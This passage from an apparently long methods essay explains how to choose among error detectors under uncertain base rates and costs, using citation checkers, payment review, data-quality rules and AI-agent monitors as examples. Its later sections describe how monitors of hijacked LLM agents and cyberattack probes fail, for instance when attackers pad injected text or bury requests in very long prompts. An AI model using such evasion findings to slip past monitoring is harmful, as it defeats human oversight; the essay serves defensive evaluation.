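Resampling fails when a detector has raised no false alarms, because every simulated test then has none either and the interval has no width. A detector that raises no false alarms on n correct items could still have an FPR of about 3/n. If the true FPR is f, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 500 correct items, the FPR could be 0.6%. At a base rate of 0.1% and a TPR of 90%, that would mean a precision of 13%, instead of the 100% that resampling would give. One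 remedy is to draw the FPR in each round from a beta distribution with parameters 1 + false alarms and 1 + correct items passed. With no false alarms, 95% of the draws fall below about 3/n.

The interval accounts only for chance variation in which items were chosen for the test. Opus's FPR rose between May and September by much more than one would expect from resampling either test.

### Changing one assumption at a time

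A one-way analysis changes one input and holds the rest at their main values. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses this method to test a simulation of checks on US food-aid payments. From October 2027, states where wrong payments make up at least 6% of benefits will have to pay part of the benefit costs. To get below 6%, a state can have staff recheck cases before payment.

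The simulation compares three ways of directing those staff. In risk-based review, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and reviewers search the riskiest for errors. In AI-based review, a language model reads every file and flags specific discrepancies. In combined review, reviewers check the AI's flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then search cases without flags. The simulation uses payment errors from real audits, but it assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the files and that 80% of its flags are genuine.

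Of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above 6%, combined review brings 26 below 6%, risk-based review 25 and AI-based review 19. Where both combined and risk-based review bring a jurisdiction below 6%, risk-based review costs a median of about seven times as much. The next table shows how that ratio changes.

| Assumption | Main value | Changed to | Cost of risk-based review ÷ combined |
|---|---|---|---|
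| Minutes to check a flag | 5 | 2.5 / 10 | 8.0 / 4.2 |
| Minutes to search one category of a case | 10 | 5 / 20 | 3.5 / 14.0 |
| Share of category searches that succeed | 50% | 80% / 90% | 2.8 / 2.5 |
| Risk model | AUC 0.77 | Knows which cases have errors | 3.0 |

Combined review stays cheaper in every row, so the result doesn't depend on any single one of these assumptions. The reach of AI-based review depends more on the assumptions, ranging from 14 to 27 jurisdictions according to which kinds of error the AI can detect.

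But several assumptions could be wrong at once. Chohlas-Wood cites a state whose experienced staff checked two categories, earned and unearned income, in under five minutes per case, or less than 2.5 minutes per category. That is faster than the fastest variation in the table. Since the cost of risk-based review is proportional to this time, the ratio would be nearer 2 than 7. If 80% of searches also succeeded and the two effects multiplied, risk-based review would be the cheaper method. Quick searches may find fewer errors, though, in which case the two assumptions should vary together. A one-way analysis can't represent either possibility.

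The simulation also fixes the share of flags that mark real errors at 80%. If it were 40%, reviewers would have to check twice as many flags to find the same number of real errors. That would lower the ratio at least as much as doubling the time per flag, which lowers it to 4.2. For an untested AI system, this share is one of the assumptions most worth varying.

### A result that holds across a hundredfold range

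*Strength Is Not Value* (Wan and Han, 2026) varied the cost ratio much more widely. It studied rules that flag suspicious rows in data tables, such as "rows with the same postcode should have the same city". Analysts often rank candidate rules by "strength", a measure of how closely the data follow them. Wan and Han planted known errors in three datasets and calculated the regret of using the strongest rule instead of the one with the lowest cost of mistakes.

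They varied the weight of a miss from a tenth of the weight of a false alarm to ten times it. On the hospital and insurance-claims datasets, all three strength measures picked the same rule in every run, and that rule never had the lowest weighted error total at any weighting. With equal weights, it made on average about 6,100 more mistakes than the best rule on the hospital data and 4,400 more on the claims data. On the third dataset, of census records, one measure picked a rule with the lowest total in 52% of runs and the other two never did, at every weighting.

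The strongest rule on the claims data was that rows with the same claim number should agree, but no two of the rows it applied to had the same claim number, so it could never flag anything. Most of the hospital choices had the same defect. The best available rule usually made no mistakes on the hospital data and at most 19 on the claims data. A configuration with no mistakes has the lowest total cost whatever the two costs are, so on the hospital data the sweep mostly confirmed what dominance already implied.

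The assumption about which values to flag mattered more. Wan and Han normally flagged only the minority values in a group of conflicting rows. When they flagged the whole group in a small comparison, the correlation between one strength measure and the share of errors caught fell from 0.79 to 0.34 on the hospital data. A sensitivity analysis therefore needs to vary the other inputs too, even if it tests a wide range for one of them.

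### Changing two or more inputs together

Suppose an operator choosing between Gemini and Opus has a best guess of 3% for the base rate and 15 for the cost ratio, with low values of 2% and 10. The best guesses give a k of 0.46, and Opus is cheaper whenever k is above 0.242. Lowering either input alone gives a k of 0.31, so a one-way analysis shows no switch. Lowering both gives 0.20, which makes Gemini cheaper. A two-way analysis would show this switch, as would the map above.

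A two-way map gives every cell equal weight, however unlikely, and holds all other inputs fixed, including the TPRs and FPRs. A probabilistic analysis assigns a distribution to each input. It then draws a value from each distribution, calculates the costs, and repeats these two steps thousands of times. Drummond and Holte note, following Adams and Hand, that experts can often give a rough distribution for the operating conditions even when they can't give a single value.

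The results depend on those distributions and on whether the inputs vary together. If attackers are most active when a missed attack does the most harm, drawing the base rate and the cost of a miss independently will understate the cost of misses. Analysts also tend to report the share of draws in which each option has the lowest cost, which can be a poor guide. Suppose the cost ratio is 10 and the base rate has a 70% chance of being 1.5% and a 30% chance of being 4.5%. Gemini is the better choice at 1.5%, and therefore in 70% of draws, but Opus has a slightly lower average cost because its advantage at 4.5% is much larger.

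### Why a fixed choice needs only the mean base rate

If the operator has to choose one configuration and keep it, the shape of the distribution of base rates doesn't matter. Rearranging the expected cost per item gives

$$C(p) = \underbrace{\mathrm{FPR}\,c_{FP}}_{a} \;+\; p\,\underbrace{\big[(1-\mathrm{TPR})\,c_{FN} - \mathrm{FPR}\,c_{FP}\big]}_{b}$$

Neither a nor b depends on p. The average of a + bp over any distribution is therefore

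$$E[C(p)] = a + b\,E[p] = C(E[p])$$

Each configuration's cost is linear in the base rate (a + b × base rate), so its average cost equals its cost at the mean base rate. The best fixed choice is the configuration with the lowest cost at that mean. It is the same whether the base rate is known to be 3% or is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. This still holds if we add a constant running cost, which changes only a, or a constant cost for handling each true alarm, which changes only b. The mean has to be taken over items, so months with more items count for more.

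The operator can also replace uncertain costs with their means, as long as the costs don't vary with the base rate. Averaging the cost ratio or k instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose the base rate is 2% and the cost ratio is equally likely to be 5 or 50. If a false alarm costs $2 and a miss costs either $10 or $100, the mean costs are $2 and $55, a ratio of 27.5, and Opus is better. If a miss costs $100 and a false alarm costs either $2 or $20, the mean costs are $100 and $11, a ratio of 9.1, and Gemini is better. The operator therefore needs to set a range in money for each cost, not only a range for the ratio.

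### When the mean is not enough

The proof requires a and b to stay constant as p changes, and they may not. Suppose the base rate is equally likely to be 1.5% or 4.5%, the cost ratio is 10, and the higher rate comes from a wave of subtler errors that lowers Opus's TPR from 0.906 to 0.75 but doesn't affect Gemini. At the mean base rate of 3% and Opus's mean TPR of 0.828, Opus's cost is equivalent to 201 false alarms per 1,000 items and Gemini's to 206. But averaging Opus's cost over the two base rates gives 213, because its TPR is lowest when errors are most common, so Gemini is the better choice. The same problem arises if costs vary with the base rate, for instance because reviewers become careless when nearly every flag is false.

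A limit on review time also means that the number of errors that get through doesn't rise in a straight line with the base rate. In the earlier example, where reviewers can open 1,700 flags from 10,000 references, 19 errors get through at a base rate of 2% and 280 at 10%. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is 150, but an operator who looked only at the mean rate of 6% would expect 117.

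An operator may also care about the worst case. If the base rate has a 25% chance of being 4.5% and a 75% chance of being 1.5%, and both TPRs are again constant, Gemini costs an average of 167 per 1,000 items and Opus 172. However, Gemini's cost could be as high as 284, while Opus's is at most 189, so a cautious operator might reasonably choose Opus despite its slightly higher average cost.

Finally, the proof doesn't apply to an operator who can learn the base rate and then switch.

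### What it is worth to learn the base rate

The value of learning the base rate is the average cost of the best fixed choice minus the average cost of choosing correctly for each rate:

$$\min_i E[C_i(p)] \;-\; E\big[\min_i C_i(p)\big]$$

The next table gives the costs for Gemini (TPR 0.476, FPR 0.050) and Opus (TPR 0.906, FPR 0.154) at a cost ratio of 10, when base rates of 1.5% and 4.5% are equally likely. Costs are per 1,000 items, in units of the cost of one false alarm.

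| | Base rate 1.5% | Base rate 4.5% | Average | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 128 | 284 | 206 | 94 |
| Opus 4.7 | 166 | 189 | 178 | 38 |
| Best for each rate | 128 | 189 | 159 | 0 |

Opus is the better choice if the operator doesn't know which rate is right. An operator who knew the rate was 1.5% would use Gemini and save 38 false alarms per 1,000 items, but one who knew it was 4.5% would still use Opus and save nothing. The two rates are equally likely, so knowing the rate would save an average of about 19 false alarms per 1,000 items. At $2 per false alarm, that is about $380 for a conference with 10,000 references. If the two possible rates were 3% and 5%, knowing which was right would save nothing, because Opus is better at both.

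An audit gives only part of this value, because its sample may not reflect the true error rate. Suppose the operator labels 100 random items and chooses Gemini if at most one is an error, which is the best rule for an audit of that size. This saves about 8 false alarms per 1,000 items on average. Labelling 300 items, and choosing Gemini if at most seven are errors, saves about 16. If labelling an item costs as much as a false alarm, the smaller audit is worth doing once there are about 13,000 items to check, and the larger one becomes the better choice at about 26,000. Below 13,000 items, it is cheaper to use Opus without an audit.

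### Regret over a range of rates and costs

Regret is more useful than a list of winners because it separates serious mistakes from harmless ones. Its maximum is also easy to find. Plotted against the base rate, a configuration's cost is a straight line and the lowest available cost is a line that bends only downwards, so the gap between them, which is the regret, is widest at one end of the range. The same is true when only the cost of a miss changes, so an operator with a range for each needs to check only the four combinations of endpoints. The next table shows these four checks for the citation checkers, with the cost of a false alarm fixed and regret again measured in false alarms per 1,000 references.

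| Base rate and cost ratio | No detector | Gemini | Opus | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 10 | 0 | 2 | 62 | 68 |
| 5%, 10 | 307 | 116 | 0 | 2 |
| 1%, 50 | 301 | 112 | 0 | 2 |
| 5%, 50 | 2,137 | 995 | 18 | 0 |
| Maximum | 2,137 | 995 | 62 | 68 |

Each of the four options is cheapest or nearly cheapest in at least one corner. But an operator could lose at most 62 by choosing Opus, and could lose 995 by choosing Gemini.

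Regret is easiest to interpret in units of cost. Wan and Han also divide it by the cost of the best option, but they have to treat any best cost below 1 as 1 to avoid dividing by zero in most of the hospital runs. An average can also mislead. On the census data, the most successful strength measure had a mean regret of 8 mistakes but a median of 0, because a few bad runs accounted for most of the total.

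### Averaging, limiting regret or keeping several detectors

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging a medical prediction model by its average performance over a range of base rates. Experts set the lower and upper limits, and the average gives equal weight to equal steps in the logarithm of the odds. If the range runs from one in 10,000 to one in 100, for example, about half the weight falls on rates below one in 1,000. This method suits conditions whose frequency differs tenfold or more between populations, and stating two limits is easier than describing a full distribution.

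Two operators who agree on the limits of the base rate can still choose different detectors if they spread the probability between those limits differently. If the base rate of fabricated references is between İlter's 0.14% and 5%, spreading the probability evenly over the log odds gives a mean of 1.4%, while spreading it evenly over the rate itself gives 2.6%. At a cost ratio of 10, the best fixed choice is Gemini in the first case and Opus in the second.

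The measure that Flores and colleagues propose also adjusts the model's threshold at each base rate before averaging, so it applies to an operator who will know the rate, not one who has to commit to a threshold in advance. In the example with Gemini and Opus, the figures for these two operators are 159 and 178, and the difference is the value of learning the rate. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes the base rate is known in use. They say that allowing for uncertain costs as well leads to formulas that are hard to compute and interpret.

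Minimising the maximum regret doesn't require assigning probabilities to the base rates. If the base rate could be 1.5% or 4.5%, this method selects Opus, whose maximum regret is 38 against Gemini's 94. Using Opus on a random 71% of items and Gemini on the rest would reduce the maximum regret to 27 but raise the average cost from 178 to 186.

The most extreme conditions in the range decide which detector has the lowest maximum regret, however improbable those conditions are. If the operator lowers the bottom of the range from 1.5% to 0.1%, Opus's maximum regret rises to 100 and Gemini, still at 94, becomes the recommended choice, even if the operator thinks 0.1% very unlikely. How much the operator can rely on a maximum-regret figure therefore depends on how good the reasons are for the ends of the range.

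Provost and Fawcett's hybrid system can switch between configurations during use, so the operator doesn't have to commit to one in advance. They cite a study of six medical datasets in which no classifier was best under all conditions, and in their own work with Ron Kohavi, one classifier dominated on only one of ten datasets. An operator who still doesn't know the conditions once the system is in use can adjust it by feedback, choosing a less sensitive configuration if there are too many false alarms and a more sensitive one if it finds too few cases.

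That feedback can mislead the operator, because reviewers see false alarms but not misses. Opus raises about 152 false alarms per 1,000 items at a base rate of 1.5% and 147 at 4.5%, so complaints about false alarms hardly depend on the rate. The number of confirmed errors is a much better signal of the rate. Opus would catch about 14 errors per 1,000 items at the lower rate and 41 at the higher, so an operator whose reviewers open every flag could usually tell the two rates apart after the first 1,000 items, provided the TPR hasn't changed.

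Switching also relies on accurate TPRs and FPRs, and Provost and Fawcett assume that the estimates are very good. Drummond and Holte add that an operator who uses test results to decide which detector to run under which conditions can't use the same results to estimate the combined system's performance. The system selects the detectors that happened to do well in the test, so the estimate will be too favourable, and the combined system needs a test on fresh data.

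## What carries over to another system

An operator with no test results may have to start from someone else's analysis. Munigety claims that the method used on GPT-2 transfers to other deployments but the dollar figures don't. Most of what an operator might want to borrow transfers less well than the method but better than the dollar figures.

| What the operator borrows | What has to be the same in both places |
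|---|---|
| The cost formula | Nothing measured, provided that misses and false alarms each have a meaningful average cost |
| A TPR | The detector, its threshold, the definition of an error and the mix of errors |
| An FPR | The detector, its threshold, the definition of an error and the mix of correct items |
| A precision | The ratio TPR/FPR and the base rate |
| A ranking by precision | The order of the detectors' TPR/FPR ratios |
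| A switch point between two detectors, as a value of k | The difference in FPR divided by the difference in TPR |
| A switch point, as a base rate | The same, and the cost ratio |
| A choice between AND and OR | Both detectors' rates, the overlap between their mistakes, and k |
| A figure in money | Both rates, the base rate and both costs |

A ranking of detectors can carry over to another system even when their error rates don't. If every detector's FPR doubled at a new site, the order by precision would stay the same, but the value of k at each switch between two detectors would double. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested four versions of a prompt with four models on 150 references. The wording alone changed a model's FPR by 10 to 37 percentage points but hardly changed the models' ranking. An operator who writes a new prompt could therefore reuse the ranking with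 some confidence, but not the switch points.

### Label shift

Label shift is a change in the base rate that leaves the mix of errors and the mix of correct items unchanged. If a conference receives twice as many fabricated references, but the proportion of each kind stays the same, a checker will catch the same share of them as before. Every calculation that varies the base rate and keeps TPR and FPR fixed assumes label shift. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* states this assumption before calculating precision at attack rates from 1% to 10%, but many papers leave it out.

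The assumption is easier to check when the two rates are broken down by kind of item:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = \sum_j w_j\,\mathrm{TPR}_j \qquad\qquad \mathrm{FPR} = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{FPR}_j$$

Here w_j is the share of errors that are of kind j, and v_j is the share of correct items that are of kind j. Under label shift, these shares stay fixed. If they change but the detector does as well as before on each kind, an operator can put the local shares into the formula and get the right answer. If new kinds of item appear, or the detector does worse on a familiar kind, the operator has to test the detector again.

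### One detector on three sets of dates

In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) used a detector unrelated to AI to check what carries over. It flags sudden moves in the price of stock-index futures as signs of an official economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of dates and compared each detection with the official record. The TPRs and FPRs in the table follow from their counts.

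| Dates searched | Number of dates | Share with an announcement | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meeting calendar | 140 | 100% | 90% | unknown | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 200 | 82% | 68% | 31% | 91% |
| Business days 6–16 of each month | 1,569 | 10.5% | 66% | 35% | 18% |

An operator who had tested the detector on the Federal Reserve dates and the first Fridays might have expected a precision of 95.5% on the business days, the average of the precisions on those two sets. The actual precision was 18.3%. The precision formula gives 17.7% with the base rate and TPR for the business days and an FPR of 36.1%, which the researchers derived from the detector's rule.

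That close match is weaker evidence for borrowing than it looks. If the formula had also used the FPR measured on the business days, it would have given exactly 18.3%, because it would only have rearranged the counts. A harder test takes both rates from the first Fridays and changes only the base rate. This predicts a precision of 21%, which is close to the measured 18.3%, but partly by luck. Only 36 of the first Fridays had no announcement, so the FPR measured on them could have been anywhere from 18% to 47%, and the forecast anywhere from 14% to 31%.

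The Federal Reserve dates couldn't be used to estimate the false positive rate, because every one of them had an announcement. A rule that flagged every date would also have had a precision of 100% on them. Because of a bug, the detector compared the price move over two minutes with the typical variation over one second, so it flagged about a third of ordinary dates. Huang and colleagues found the bug by calculating how often the rule would flag random price movements.

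### A different mix of correct items

The detector of hijacked agents flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of hard ones, and its precision fell from 11.7% to 3.9% on hard cases. The mix of sessions also affects whether the detector is worth using. At a cost ratio of 50, it is better than flagging nothing once the attack rate passes 0.3% if all harmless sessions are ordinary, but only past 1.0% if all are hard. An operator who estimates that a tenth of local harmless sessions are hard can calculate an FPR of 14.5% without labelling any attacks.

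HALLMARK gives a milder example. Kim and colleagues built a second portion of the benchmark in the same way as the first. On that portion, Gemini's FPR was 5.9% instead of 5.0%, Sonnet's was 18.7% instead of 16.1%, and Opus's was 20.5% instead of 15.4%. If their TPRs stayed the same, Sonnet would dominate Opus. At a cost ratio of 10, an operator should then switch from Gemini to Sonnet at a base rate of 2.8%, instead of from Gemini to Opus at 2.4%. The original advice would have done little harm, since Opus and Sonnet have nearly the same expected cost.

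More recent papers cause a much bigger change. On 300 genuine references from 2024 and 2025, newer than nearly all those in the main benchmark, the FPR of GPT-5.1 without lookups rose from 41.1% to 75.9%, and eight of the twelve language models tested flagged between 59.5% and 88.7%. These models tend to flag papers published after their training data ends as fabricated. New papers cite a lot of recent work, so a conference that relied on these models' FPRs from the main benchmark could greatly underestimate the number of false alarms.

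The FPRs of Opus and Sonnet hardly changed in this test, and were 7.3% and 12.0% in the May runs. These two had the latest training data of the models tested, and the researchers can't rule out that both models had memorised the records. If so, their FPRs would also rise once authors cited papers newer than that data. Telling a model when its training data ends reduced the false alarms, but mostly because the model then declined to give a verdict.

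### Unfamiliar tools and a new benchmark

AI agents work by calling tools, such as an email client or a payment service, and a detector can learn which tools hijacked agents tend to use. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* compared three detectors that differ in how much they rely on tool identity. The first is a small neural network that takes the sequence of tools as input. The second is a simpler model that uses how often an agent calls each tool, along with general features of its behaviour, such as the number of steps. The third uses only those general features.

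When all the tools were familiar from training, the neural network had the highest AUC (0.936), followed by the tool-counting model (0.879) and the behaviour model (0.830). Hiding every tool name, to imitate a system with new tools, reversed the order. The behaviour model stayed at 0.830, while the tool-counting model fell to 0.787 and the neural network to 0.674. The rankings crossed when somewhere between 48% and 78% of tool calls used familiar tools.

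The neural network treats any new tool as "unknown", but its training data included no unknown tools, so its response to them was arbitrary and happened to push harmless sessions towards an alarm. At a fixed threshold, its FPR rose from 4.5% when all tools were familiar to 73.7% when none were. Replacing a fifth of the tool names with "unknown" during training largely fixed the problem, keeping the FPR between 5.3% and 7.0%. These results come from synthetic sessions in the AgentDrift benchmark. In a similar test on recorded sessions from the AgentDojo benchmark, the reversal did not appear consistently.

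The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs reached 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the task was learnable. The detectors failed to transfer partly because a detector can do well on either benchmark by recognising how that benchmark's data was written. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of hijacked sessions and in no harmless ones. Searching for those phrases gives an AUC of 0.998 but would be useless against an attacker who used different wording.

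AlignmentCheck, a monitor trained on neither benchmark, carried over only in part. It is a prompt, published by Meta, that a language model uses to check whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's request. The next table shows its results with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the model.

| Benchmark | TPR | FPR | Precision at a 2% attack rate | Attack rate above which it beats flagging nothing (cost ratio 50) |
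|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% | 0.09% |

The TPR is almost the same on both benchmarks, but the FPR differs by a factor of eight. An operator with an attack rate of 0.3% would use this monitor based on the AgentDojo figures but reject it based on the AgentDrift ones. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the AgentDojo figures may overstate the monitor's performance.

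### From short inputs to long ones

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyberattack probes only on fairly short prompts. They also tested the probes on very long prompts, made by surrounding a request with large amounts of computer code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

An attention probe takes a weighted average over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request has little effect on the score of a very long prompt. The researchers' preferred design instead averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table shows both probes and the point at which the windowed probe becomes the better choice. The false positive rates are for ordinary traffic, mostly coding requests, not for harmless questions about security.

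| Prompts | Attention probe, TPR | Attention probe, FPR | Windowed probe, TPR | Windowed probe, FPR | k* | Switch point at cost ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 90.0% | 0.3% | 91.4% | 0.7% | 0.29 | 2.8% |
| Long | 12.1% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.2% | 0.0145 | 0.14% |

The switch point falls by a factor of about 20. Even if long prompts make up only a tenth of attacks and a tenth of harmless traffic, it falls to 0.5%. An operator with an attack rate of 1% who relied on the results for short prompts would choose the attention probe, although the windowed probe would be better for the actual traffic. The exact switch point for short prompts is uncertain, because the probes' FPRs on those prompts differ by only 0.4 percentage points and are rounded to a tenth of a point.

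Longer prompts can also raise the FPR. A probe that uses the highest score anywhere in a prompt has more chances to raise a false alarm when the prompt is longer. One such design wrongly flagged 1.9% of short prompts and 44% of long ones. Adding long prompts to the attention probe's training data brought its TPR on them to 98.7%, but training then took 22 times as much compute.

### A different definition of an error

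Some conferences might not count a real paper cited with the wrong venue as an error. In four of HALLMARK's 14 types of bad reference, the reference gives wrong details for a real work. When Kim and colleagues counted flags on those four types as false accusations, the rule-based checker alone ranked ahead of the cascade that combines it with a language model.

Under the original definition, the cascade has a higher TPR than the checker (0.990 against 0.820) and a lower FPR (0.037 against 0.051). If running costs don't matter, the cascade is therefore the better choice at any base rate and cost ratio. A new definition can make the checker the better choice, because some references that counted as errors would now count as correct. The 14 types are roughly equally common, so this would apply to about 170 of the 606 bad references. A cascade that flags nearly all of those 170 would have an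 FPR of around 0.28. In real submissions, the effect would depend on how often authors make such mistakes, which nobody has measured well.

The definition of an error also changes the base rate, and the gap between İlter's estimate and HALLMARK's may be an example. An operator who takes a base rate from one study and a TPR from another therefore needs to check that both are based on the same definition.

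### When errors are both rarer and subtler

In medicine, a test's accuracy often changes with the base rate. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses. Within each meta-analysis, it compared the quarter of studies where the disease was most common with the quarter where it was least common. Where the disease was most common, the odds of catching a case were 1.47 times as high, but the odds of correctly clearing a healthy person were 0.47 times as high. If a test has a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 10% where the disease is least common, those ratios imply a TPR of about 85% and an FPR of about 19% where it is most common.

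The usual explanation for this is case mix, which doctors call the spectrum effect; a higher base rate doesn't cause it by itself. A specialist clinic sees more sick people than a family doctor does, and they tend to be more seriously ill. Many of its healthy patients have symptoms or risk factors that make them look ill. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* demonstrates the effect with a trait that varies by degree. Lowering the trait's average level while holding the threshold constant reduces the base rate, the TPR and the FPR together.

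The same could happen with AI outputs whose faults are a matter of degree. Suppose an AI drafts clinical notes whose levels of inaccuracy follow a bell curve, and a note counts as an error if its level is above a fixed limit. A detector estimates each note's level with random noise half as wide as the bell curve, and flags the note if the estimate is above the limit. If the notes become more accurate on average, so that errors fall from 50% to 2.3% of notes, the detector's rates change as follows.

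| Base rate | TPR | FPR | Precision | Precision if TPR and FPR had stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 15% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.3% | 73% | 2.1% | 45% | 12% |

Most of the remaining errors are just over the limit, so the detector misses more of them. But most correct notes are now well below it, so false alarms fall sharply. An operator who varied only the base rate would expect about seven false alarms for each error caught, but the real figure would be slightly more than one.

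The link between low base rates and low FPRs appears when the same process produces both the errors and the correct items, so operators can't assume it will hold in their own system. A benchmark's makers choose its base rate, which may have no connection with how subtle the errors are. The TPR also doesn't always fall when errors become rarer, as the earlier example of a wave of subtler errors shows. Murad and colleagues advise doctors to compare the base rate in a published study with their own, because a large difference suggests that the patients differ in other ways too. Only 7 of the 92 systematic reviews in their sample had analysed accuracy separately by base rate.

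### Reviewers who miss rare errors

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. About 1% of the mammograms the radiologists saw in that period showed cancer. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, so half of the mammograms they saw in it showed cancer.

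In normal work the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, and in the session they missed 12%. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed. The false positive rate was lower in normal work, at 20% against 27%, but that difference could be due to chance. The two settings differed in more than the base rate, since the radiologists knew that the session was an experiment. But an earlier laboratory experiment modelled on baggage screening found a similar pattern. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when about 1% did.

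For a reviewer who opens only flagged items, the base rate of errors is the detector's precision, which is only 10.7% for Opus in the earlier example of 10,000 references. At a similar base rate in the laboratory, people missed 16% of targets. If reviewers missed the same share of the 181 bad references that Opus flags, about 29 would get through, and the detector and reviewers together would have a TPR of 76% instead of 91%. A more precise detector would help reviewers catch more of the bad references it flags, a benefit the cost formula leaves out. A low base rate may affect reviewers less with references than with images, because they can look up a reference and don't have to spot anything faint.

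The same effect can distort tests of human reviewers. In a trial where half the items are errors, reviewers may have a much lower miss rate than they would in daily work.

### When the detector changes what it has to detect

A borrowed TPR was usually measured on errors made by people who weren't expecting the detector. Suppose authors know that a conference will check their references with Opus, and half of the bad references belong to authors who run Opus first and correct the errors it finds. Out of 10,000 references, the number of bad ones would fall from 200 to about 110. Opus would still miss 19 of these, assuming it gives the same verdict each time, so its TPR would fall from 91% to about 83%. If every author did this, only the 19 bad references that Opus misses would remain, so the base rate would be 0.19% and the TPR would be zero.

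In this example the conference ends up with fewer bad references, so the check has worked even though the detector no longer catches anything. Attackers who learn about a detector may instead keep attacking and change their methods. An attacker partly controls the text that a hijacked agent reads. *What Standard Evaluations Hide* reports that when this text was 1,200 characters longer, the tool-counting detector's TPR fell from 77.1% to 3.3% and the neural network's fell from 68.2% to zero. The researchers did not test whether the longer attacks would still hijack an agent. Of the eleven published evaluations they reviewed, only one tested attackers who adapt to the detector.

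### What to measure before relying on a borrowed result

An operator can check the main assumptions with a modest amount of local data:

1. Write down what counts as an error, and have people label a random sample of local items by that definition. This gives a first estimate of the base rate.
2. Run each candidate detector on the correct items in the sample, and compare its FPR with the published one. Do this separately for kinds of item that might differ, such as long and short prompts or old and recent papers.
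3. Measure the TPR on real local errors. If there are too few, add known errors to normal traffic, as Evans and colleagues did. They suggest making this a routine audit, and it tests the reviewers along with the detector. Artificial errors may be easier to catch than real ones, though.
4. If the plan is to combine detectors, count how often they make the same mistakes on these items.
5. Repeat the checks when the model, the prompt or the traffic changes, and at regular intervals if an outside company hosts the model.

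Unlabelled data is not a good substitute. In the study of hijacked agents, the researchers adjusted each threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions from a new setting so that the detector raised as many alerts as before. This lowered the tool-counting detector's FPR from 50–72% to 22–31%, but after the same adjustment the neural network caught only 12–27% of attacks.

The borrowed analysis is mainly useful for showing an operator which measurement to make first. Suppose the base rate is about 3%, the cost ratio is 10, and the published figures favour Opus over Gemini. If Gemini's rates stay the same, the choice reverses when Opus's TPR falls from 90.6% to below 81%, or when its FPR rises from 15.4% to above 18.3%. A much smaller change in the FPR is therefore enough to reverse the choice, and Opus's FPR was already 20.5% on the second portion of HALLMARK. Measuring the FPR also takes fewer checks.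 An operator can measure it to within three percentage points with about 600 references, nearly all of which will be genuine. Measuring the TPR to within nine points takes only about 40 bad references, but at a base rate of 3% an operator would have to check more than 1,200 references to find them.
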